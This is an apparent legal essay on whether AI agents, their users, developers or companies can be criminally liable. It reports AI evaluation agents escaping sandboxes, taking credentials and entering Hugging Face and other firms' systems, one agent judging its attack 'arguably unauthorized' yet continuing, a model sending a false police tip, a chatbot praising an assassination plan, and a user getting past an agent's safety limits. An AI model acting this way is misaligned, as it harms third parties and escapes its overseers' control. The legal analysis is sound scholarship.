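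Abbott, who also proposed the "reasonable computer", and Sarch take seriously the idea that software could have a guilty mind, but they reject it. They begin with a program called Random Darknet Shopper. Artists gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which the artists exhibited in a Swiss gallery. In 2015 the police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

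That case was fairly easy because identifiable people had deployed the program on a market for illegal goods. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms. It learns to look for bargains on other websites and eventually buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call this a "Hard AI Crime", meaning that software does what a criminal would do but no identifiable person acted with criminal fault.

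They argue that punishing the software could deter future harm and express public condemnation. They also offer three replies to the objection that software can't be culpable. Courts could impute a person's state of mind to it, as they do with companies. Legislators could create strict liability offences for it. Or lawyers could work out what should count as a mental state in a machine.

Imputation seems least helpful for Hard AI Crimes, where it is most needed, because there is usually no guilty person whose state of mind a court could attribute to the software. Strict liability avoids this problem by not requiring a guilty mind, but it also gives up the main reason for condemning anyone. Only the third reply addresses the standard argument directly, and it would require lawmakers to accept functional states as real mental states.

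Abbott and Sarch conclude that the theoretical case for convicting software is coherent but the drawbacks are too great. Convictions could confuse people about what guilt means, harm innocent people who depend on the software, and create pressure to give software rights. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability. That conclusion seems right, and the comparison with companies helps explain why.

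### How far companies are a precedent

A 2019 review of 25 Australian federal statutes, cited in Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, found 2,898 offences that might apply to companies. Hallevy sees no important legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI system. Ying Hu, another legal scholar, compares a robot's moral algorithms to a company's internal procedures for making decisions. According to Abbott and Sarch, Hu would hold a robot criminally liable only if it can make significant moral decisions, communicate them to humans, and act without immediate human supervision.

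A company can be guilty without having a mind of its own, but its guilt usually begins with the state of mind of someone who works for it. If an employee bribes an official to win a contract, the court can attribute that employee's intention to the company. The importer's agent has no such person inside it. The comparison between companies and software is more persuasive when a company causes harm through bad procedures and no individual is clearly to blame, since software can go wrong in the same way. But a company's directors can read the judgment, worry about the next fine and change the procedures, whereas with software the developer would have to do all of that.

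A company also owns assets, so a $100,000 fine leaves its shareholders with less and gives them and the managers a reason to prevent another offence. A software agent owns nothing that a court could take. Legislators could require each agent to have a fund, a little like the one some Roman masters gave to the people they enslaved. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master's liability for dealings connected with such a fund was limited to its value. But whoever had to supply the agent's fund would in effect be paying the fine, without proof that they had done anything wrong.

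### What punishment would achieve

Suppose a court convicts the importer's agent, and 10,000 copies of it are running for different customers. Deleting only the importer's copy would leave 9,999 that might do the same thing. Deleting all of them would punish customers whose agents had done nothing wrong, and the developer could still release a nearly identical model the next day. Gervais and Nay similarly object that AI agents can escape any penalty by changing into other versions.

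Stopping dangerous software does not require a conviction. The developer can retrain it, the importer can switch it off, and a regulator with the right powers can order a recall. An agent might behave better if it had learned that courts delete agents that break the law, but its developer could produce the same improvement more directly through training. The threat of losing a valuable product could influence the developer, and so could a fine or damages award.

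The argument for condemnation is harder to dismiss. The supplier might want a court to say publicly that someone wronged it, and the court would not be saying that by holding a careful importer civilly liable. But convicting the agent would be a strange way to condemn the wrong if the agent could not understand the condemnation. A conviction could also make it easier for the people who built or deployed the agent to treat the matter as closed.

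Of the reasons for punishing software, desert has the least support. Gervais and Nay reject machine guilt because punishment presupposes something that people can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way. If a software agent can recognise a legal rule and choose another action, it may have some of the capacity to obey the law that Hart thought fair punishment requires. Evidence that it could understand blame, or that a penalty would matter to it, would strengthen the case for desert, but the experiments on persistence and bargaining tested for neither.

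## Tracing guilt to a user, a developer or a company

No court can convict the agent, so a prosecutor who wants to punish someone for the lost order file has to find a guilty person or company. The prosecutor could argue that the importer used the agent as a tool, that someone deliberately helped with a crime, that starting or releasing the agent was itself a guilty act, or that a company is guilty. Each argument succeeds in some cases, but for serious crimes they all depend on what a human intended, knew or foresaw.

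### Software as an instrument

People sometimes commit crimes through others who don't know what they are doing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murdering the child. His wife was an innocent agent, meaning someone who performs the act of a crime without the fault it requires.

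The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for a defendant who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the prohibited act. Software isn't a person, so a court may not need the rule. If the importer tells the agent to break into the supplier's system, the court can treat the agent as a tool the importer used.

The importer could argue that the agent chose how to do it, but courts are unlikely to treat software's choices as free and informed as long as they regard it as a tool. The argument can work when a human being makes the choice. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who handed over a syringe of heroin had not caused the user's death, because the user was an informed adult who freely injected himself.

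A person can use both software and other people as instruments of a crime. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) gives the example of a cyberwarfare specialist who secretly corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy's forces deploy the system without knowing about the corruption, and it kills civilians. The specialist intended those deaths, so the forces' ignorance is no defence for the specialist.

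Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where software agents can hire people. In one of Krook's examples, a user gets round an agent's safety limits and tells it to organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires separate people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find a major sporting event and buy tickets to it. Each job is lawful on its own, and workers who know nothing of the plan are innocent agents. A worker who strongly suspects the truth and avoids asking may be wilfully blind. The user is guilty whether or not the workers suspect the plan.

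This approach fails when nobody behind the software has a guilty mind. The importer asked only for a lawful refund, so the agent was not carrying out anyone's criminal intention.

Tracing guilt to a user can also fail when the user wants one crime and the agent commits another. Krook suggests that the user is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. English judges used to apply that rule to people who committed crimes together, but the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of intention. Suppose a user tells an agent to copy a rival's customer list, realising that the agent might wipe the database. If it does, the user may be guilty of reckless damage, but having foreseen the damage does not by itself mean that they intended it.

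### Helping someone else commit a crime

A person who aids or encourages a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it, and the help or encouragement can be very slight. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the English Court of Appeal accepted that if a man says he is going to kill his wife, answering "oh goody" may be enough.

In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it replied "I'm impressed". When he said that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise". Police later caught him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, someone who helps or encourages a crime. But the app could not be guilty, and its developer would be guilty only if someone there had meant to encourage him.

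In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires both an act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate it. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for lawyers, compares two prosecutions to show what does and doesn't meet this standard.

Backpage was a website full of prostitution advertisements. According to the indictment, its staff removed explicit wording from the advertisements, published them, and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. The chief executive pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three other officers on some of the charges. The government also prosecuted FedEx, which had delivered drugs for online pharmacies, allegedly after officials had warned it several times that the pharmacies were breaking the law. The government dropped the case four days into the trial in 2016, after the judge expressed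 doubt that it could prove the company's knowledge and intent. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, whereas Backpage had shaped its service around lawbreakers.

By that comparison, most AI developers look more like FedEx. A general-purpose agent does lawful work for most of its customers, and knowing that some of them will misuse it doesn't mean the developer intends to help them. A developer that taught customers to switch off the safety filters so they could write fraudulent emails would look more like Backpage. Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency software but added that the law is technology neutral.

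English law is somewhat stricter on the helper. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge clerk told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit, then gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court held that the Board had aided the driver's offence, although it had nothing to gain. Mr Justice Devlin reasoned that a man who knowingly sells a gun to a murderer can be an accessory even if he cares only about the money. An English developer could therefore be guilty without wanting the crime to succeed, but someone at the developer would still have to know about the crime.

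### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is testing how far liability for aiding a crime extends. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people and wounding six in a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. A year later the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with the chatbot. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that in the hours and minutes before the attack, Ikner asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

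Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His office relied on a Florida statute under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find on the public internet and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, 2026).

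The public availability of the answers matters less than OpenAI suggests. Someone who tells a gunman when a building will be full, intending to help him kill, is guilty even if the opening hours are on the door. The stronger defence is lack of intent, because Florida's standard jury instruction requires the helper to have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A librarian who answered the same questions without suspecting anything would be innocent, so Uthmeier's remark about a human chatbot assumes the intent that a prosecutor would have to prove.

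To convict OpenAI, prosecutors would probably need at least one employee who knew what Ikner was planning and meant to help. The subpoena covered OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes, and lists of managers and staff, which could show who was responsible for such conversations. In September 2026 Uthmeier was still asking how aware executives had been and what "intentionality" there was. So far he has mostly criticized OpenAI publicly for not warning the police after the questions. A failure to warn could support a negligence claim if OpenAI had a duty to warn, but it is poor evidence that anyone wanted the shooting to happen.

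The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing on 8 September 2026 and mentioned no charges against OpenAI. By then, Uthmeier's office had extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida students, whose suspected killer had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. Also on 8 September, Uthmeier proposed a new offence for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes, but he did not specify what the company must know or intend. The proposal suggests he sees limits to the existing law. Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026) reported that Ikner's trial will not begin until June 2027.

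Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil case that does not require proof of intent to help a murderer. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. In a separate civil suit over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

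Civil law has its own version of aiding and abetting. Rinkerman notes that the judge's early ruling in *Garcia* also allowed a claim that Google had aided the chatbot developer's wrongs.

### Fault at the moment of deployment

If nobody intended or assisted a crime, a prosecutor can look at the earlier decision to start or release the agent. But the fault must normally exist at the time of the act. A driver who accidentally kills an enemy and is glad afterwards is not a murderer, because the driver did not want to kill at the time.

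Courts can often satisfy this requirement by choosing which act to judge. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a New York driver who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures had one at the wheel, and his car killed four children. He could not form any thought when the car hit them. The state's highest court still allowed the prosecution because he had chosen to drive knowing that a seizure might come without warning.

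Starting an agent is similar. After the earlier break-in to a customer's system, the importer knows what the agent may do and starts it anyway with the same access. If a crime requires only recklessness about a result, the prosecutor can rely on the importer's state of mind at startup, even if the importer is asleep when the result occurs.

Fault may also arise later, when a person realises they have created a danger and does nothing about it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he realised this he had to do what he reasonably could to limit the danger. By the same reasoning, an importer who sees that the agent is damaging the supplier's files, and could stop it with one click, may be guilty of the damage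 that follows.

Neither approach helps when the crime requires more than recklessness. For basic unauthorised access under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a person must intend to get access and know at that time that it is unauthorised. An importer who thinks a break-in is possible but hopes it won't happen doesn't intend one. In Coco's example, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and it destroys a school. If the general did not want that result, the statute of the International Criminal Court usually requires awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", so knowing that it might occur is probably not enough.

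Developers are further away from the harm. Just Security discusses Ford's prosecution for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), by contrast, a Californian faced a murder charge after one of her two huge dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. California's Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder if she had been aware that she was endangering life.

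Just Security infers that a developer is unlikely to be criminally liable just for being generally aware that a model may cause harm. A developer that refused to add a feasible safeguard after repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious danger would be much more exposed.

Having many customers complicates the question of what a developer knows. Suppose an agent breaks into a computer once in every million tasks on average, and customers run 10 million tasks a month. The developer should expect about 10 break-ins a month, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. On a literal reading of the Code, this seems to count as knowledge, because the developer is practically certain that its product will cause a break-in.

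Lawyers don't usually reason this way. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly sure that a worker will die eventually, but nobody would call that a knowing killing. The prosecutor has to consider the particular incident, and the chance of that was one in a million. A more sensible question is whether the overall risk was justified, which is a question about recklessness and about what the developer could have done to reduce the risk. Ten break-ins a month would be hard to justify if a simple approval step would prevent nine of them.

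### How a company can be guilty

Suppose that the importer is a company with 50 employees. In the United States, a crime by almost any of them can make the company guilty. The rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which an assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for favoured customers. The Supreme Court held that a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule is the criminal version of vicarious liability, and lawyers call it respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer".

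American prosecutors have sometimes tried to show what a company knew by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, even if each knew only part of the reporting requirement. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

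This theory of collective knowledge is controversial because it can make a company guilty when every employee is innocent. Another federal appeals court refused to use it in a civil fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). Even in *Bank of New England*, the prosecution also had to prove that the bank had broken the reporting rules wilfully, and combining what different employees knew doesn't prove wilfulness.

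English judges were traditionally much more reluctant to convict companies. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had charged a customer more than its poster advertised because the manager failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager's failure was not Tesco's own, since he was not part of its "directing mind and will". That test made small firms easier to convict than large ones, whose directors rarely deal with the details.

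Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If a senior manager commits an economic crime such as fraud while acting within their authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to criminal offences generally.

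The table applies these rules to a crime that requires knowledge, such as knowingly breaking into the supplier's system.

| What people at the importing company knew | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| The operations director told the agent to break in | The company is guilty | The company is guilty |
| A junior clerk did so to recover the company's money | The company is guilty | The company is probably not guilty |
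| Three employees each knew one relevant fact | Disputed | The company is probably not guilty |
| Nobody knew, but the agent's records show that it had no permission | The company is probably not guilty | The company is probably not guilty |

The last row matters most for software agents. All these rules attribute people's states of mind to a company, and software isn't an employee, let alone a senior manager. Just Security expects companies to face more criminal liability through their agents, and suggests that courts might ask whether an agent acted within the scope of its "employment". Even then, the court would have to find a state of mind in the agent or hold the company liable without one.

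Attributing employees' collective knowledge to the company doesn't supply the missing knowledge either. Suppose one employee knows that the old password is in the company's email, another knows that the agent can read the email, and a third knows that the supplier has never allowed anyone in. If their knowledge is combined, the company knows that a break-in is possible and would be unauthorised, but not that one is happening.

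Australian judges have developed an idea that fits software better. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case, a college had removed checks that protected students from unsuitable enrolments. Krook cites the judgments for the view that a company's state of mind can be found in the systems it adopts, and that automated processes can count against the company if senior people authorised the system. On this view, a firm might show its recklessness by giving its agents every password and removing all approval steps. The approach is useful when managers designed the dangerous system on purpose, but it can't show that the company intended an unexpected fault in the software.

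Some offences, such as the food safety offence in *Park*, avoid the problem because they don't require knowledge. No comparable rule makes executives liable for what software agents do in general.

### Whose knowledge counts when an algorithm makes a contract

A Singapore court faced a civil version of the same problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, a fault cut off Quoine's system from outside market prices. Its software then forced some customers to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set that as a fallback price in case market data ran short. The computers made 13 trades before anyone noticed, and Quoine cancelled them the next day.

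B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the trades were void because they rested on an obvious mistake. That defence depends on what the other party knew, and no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades happened. He had not set the price thinking that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, so the contracts were valid and Quoine was liable.

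Lord Mance, dissenting, thought it artificial to search the programmer's mind for thoughts about events he had not anticipated. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. In his view, no reasonable trader would have thought those prices were genuine.

The majority's approach makes sense for the program in that case, which was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output). The programmer had chosen the price, and the court could ask him why. The approach is much less helpful with the importer's agent, because nobody wrote an instruction to try old passwords. The developer's engineers had never heard of the supplier, and the importer, who knew of the supplier, didn't write the program. A criminal court that looked for the programmer's knowledge of the break-in would probably find none. A court using Lord Mance's approach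 would find an answer more often, but his test is objective, and applying it in criminal law would bring back negligence for crimes that require knowledge.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions its models had taken on real websites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and other coverage, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

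In Pennsylvania it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. A person who typed in an invented tip would plainly be guilty. For anyone to be guilty in this case, they must have known at the time that the information was false, and it is hard to say who did. Anthropic described the action as unintended, and the delay suggests that nobody there knew about it in July. Employees found out two months later, but that does not mean they had a guilty mind in July.

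The other routes fail for the same reason. The model was an employee's instrument for deceiving the police only if that employee wanted it to send the tip. Nobody could have intended to help with a false report they didn't know about. If some engineers had realised that a model with internet access might send invented information to a real organisation, they could have been reckless, but the offence requires knowledge. Since no employee knew, a court would have no knowledge to attribute to the company.

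A negligence claim would also fail, because a tip in a spam folder causes no loss that the law compensates. If the model had named a real person and the police had arrested them, that person could argue that Anthropic was negligent in not keeping its tests off live websites. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which suggests that the precaution was feasible but doesn't show how burdensome it was.

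### How large the responsibility gap is

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines that their makers can't predict or control. Krook argues that software agents now create such a gap in criminal law. In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hires people online to create the company and run its meetings, and gets the scheme working within weeks. On Krook's analysis, the user, who is horrified, didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee it, the hired workers may not have known, and nobody can prosecute the agent. The victims have been wronged, but there is no penalty to deter similar schemes.

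Krook considers five scenarios: this one, a user who wants a crime committed, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a network of agents that give each other tasks. Each involves a user, an agent, a developer and a hired worker, which makes 20 possible outcomes. Krook finds clear liability in one, liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in 10, and no liability in nine.

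These figures make the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine findings of no liability concern the agent, which isn't liable in any scenario. A gap also exists only if everyone involved escapes liability. When a user deliberately orders a bank robbery, it is no more troubling that the developer and the van driver are innocent than that the shop that sold the robber a mask is. Failure to identify a user is a problem of investigation rather than a defect in the law, as it is with an unsolved burglary. The serious cases are the pyramid scheme and the network of agents, where investigators might discover every fact and still find nobody with a guilty mind.

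Even there, fault short of intention may be enough. Krook accepts that a developer that foresees cyberattacks and adds no safeguards could be negligent, and that users will find it harder to plead ignorance as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. The computer intrusions by AI agents in 2026 have probably already weakened that excuse. A user who gives an agent a bank card and an open-ended order to make money, then doesn't check on it for weeks, can hardly claim to have been careful. If the user discovers the scheme and lets it continue, they do so with the knowledge they lacked before.

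But fraud normally requires dishonesty, so the careless user in Krook's example might well escape conviction. Civil law covers more, because the victims of the pyramid scheme could sue the user or the developer for negligence, although a duty of care is harder to establish when the loss is purely financial. If their money reached the user, they may be able to recover it without proving any fault, because a person who receives a mistaken payment usually has to return it. The prospect of damages also gives users and developers a reason to take care, so Krook goes too far in suggesting there is no deterrent without criminal liability.

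Guilt is hardest to trace in a network of agents. If one company's agent hires a second company's agent, which passes part of the job to a third, each developer can say that its product worked as intended and that the crime came from the combination. Perhaps no employee at any of the companies knew enough to be reckless. A victim could still sue the user who started the chain, or a developer that let its agent take orders from strangers without any checks, but would have to prove which link caused the harm.

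## AI agents that entered other organisations' computers

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody at either company had told the models to do so. These cases resemble the importer's, except that each company was running its own model, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user.

### What the two companies disclosed

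OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The tests were supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents escaped the sandbox and that by 11 July they were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the test. Over several days they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

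The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left the safeguards off on purpose, to measure the most the models could do. Staff also had some warning. In late May a team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to, and in early July heavy activity by agents caused an outage. Security staff closed a route they knew about, and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the managers who dealt with the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI used automated monitors to check agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests.

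Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the intrusion. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says one of its security alerts, on 19 July, led its staff to the agents. The California Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, that OpenAI itself reported learning of the attack from Hugging Face. By either account, nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening.

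OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

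In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company it had not targeted. In the third, Claude broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

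Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. According to the state, agents also took data from Australian government websites, and OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. OpenAI's spokesperson said every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem.

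### The offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American federal law against hacking. It covers "protected" computers, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences are relevant here.

| Offence | Fault about the entry | Fault about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2) | The person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None, but the person must obtain information |
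| Intentional damage, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | No entry is necessary; the person knowingly transmits a program, code or command | The person intends to cause damage |
| Reckless damage, § 1030(a)(5)(B) | The person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Recklessness about the damage |
| Damage and loss, § 1030(a)(5)(C) | The person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None, but the access must cause damage and loss |

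Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to damage another organisation's computers, so a charge of intentional damage would fail. For every other offence in the table, a prosecutor must prove that a person intentionally entered a computer without authorisation.

### Who "accesses" a computer

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered this question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant so that Amazon could block it. In March a trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site until the case was decided, because Amazon seemed likely to win.

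According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The firm says that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

The appeals court lifted the ban. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's holding that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer who sent the assistant to Amazon was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's theory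 could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

The ruling doesn't entirely remove that worry. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in comments on McCarthy's post that if the customers are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might try to sue them instead. The court said only that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

The decision is also narrow because the court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result might have been different if Perplexity had controlled the agent more closely or if its servers had contacted Amazon's directly.

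OpenAI was in roughly this situation. The agents ran on its own computers, and no customer had given them a task. OpenAI was both the tool's developer and its user, so under the reasoning in *Amazon* it is the obvious candidate to be treated as the person who accessed Hugging Face.

OpenAI could reply that a tool's access to a computer counts as a person's access only if that person used the tool to get it. Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to visit Amazon, whereas nobody at OpenAI had asked for anything from Hugging Face. This argument implies that no person accessed Hugging Face, which seems odd, and OpenAI probably doesn't need it because it could deny intent instead. If a parked car rolls through a neighbour's fence, we would naturally say that the owner's car entered the garden but that the owner didn't intend it to.

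The importer's case could depend on where the agent runs. If it runs through a browser on the importer's computer, the importer is more likely to be the person who accessed the supplier's system. If it runs on the developer's servers and contacts the supplier from there, that person might be the developer. But the developer has never heard of the supplier, so its access would be even harder to call intentional.

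### Whether anyone intended the entry

Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the Act in 1986, partly to avoid prosecuting people who accidentally open someone else's files. The Act does not require malice, so a student who breaks into a bank's computer out of curiosity is guilty. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malice does not settle whether OpenAI broke the Act, but on OpenAI's account it did not intend to enter Hugging Face's systems either.

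The agents' records come closer to showing a guilty mind. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" because Hugging Face was an external service, then reasoned that it still had to reach its goal. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join in. An investigator would need this kind of evidence to show that software had registered that it lacked permission. But no one at OpenAI read these notes at the time, so they don't show what any person intended or knew. An employee who had read them and let the test continue would be in a much worse legal position.

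Anthropic's staff wanted Claude to break into a computer, but they thought the target was a simulated machine set up by Irregular. If "intentionally" applied only to the access and not to the lack of authorisation, a prosecutor could argue that Anthropic intentionally accessed a computer it had no permission to enter. That would make Anthropic, which had misunderstood how a test environment was connected, easier to convict than OpenAI, whose staff had seen warning signs. A court is unlikely to read the Act that way after *Ruan*, in which the Supreme Court required proof that doctors knew or intended that their prescriptions were unauthorised.

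Anthropic didn't know how often its runs led to intrusions until it had reviewed the tests. The rate was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a company knew this rate and planned as many runs again, it could expect about six more intrusions, and a prosecutor might argue that at least one was practically certain. But even if Anthropic had known the rate, a court would probably treat it like the skyscraper builder and ask whether it was reckless instead.

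Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that wilful blindness may matter when a company uses capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get results. Under *Global-Tech*, leaving the monitors off would count as wilful blindness only if staff thought a break-in was highly probable and left them off to avoid finding out. There is no published evidence that they did. Even if they had, wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, and the Act requires intention.

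### The recklessness theory and the Morris worm

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that recklessness may be enough for liability, because § 1030(a)(5)(B) has a "built-in recklessness standard". On their theory, a company could be liable if it runs a highly capable model, tells it to exploit software, deliberately turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks.

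This is a plausible description of recklessness. A jury might well find that someone who knew about the forbidden internet access in May and restarted the tests in July disregarded a substantial risk. OpenAI would reply that it had tested the sandbox, that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and that the people who restarted the tests had not seen the warning signs.

The offence applies to someone who intentionally enters a protected computer without permission and, "as a result of such conduct, recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is the fault requirement for the damage only. "Such conduct" refers to the intentional entry, so recklessly running a test is not enough. The next offence in the statute, § 1030(a)(5)(C), requires no fault about the damage at all, which shows that the main obstacle is proving that somebody meant to enter, rather than proving recklessness.

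Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet to show how poor its security was. He meant it to spread quietly and do no harm. To stop copies from filling up a computer, he made the program check whether one was already running there. But someone could have blocked the program by making computers falsely report that a copy was running, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven.

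Morris badly underestimated how often the program would reach the same computer. After 70 visits, a computer would have had about ten extra copies. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding, and dealing with the program cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. The court sentenced Morris to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, and fined him $10,050.

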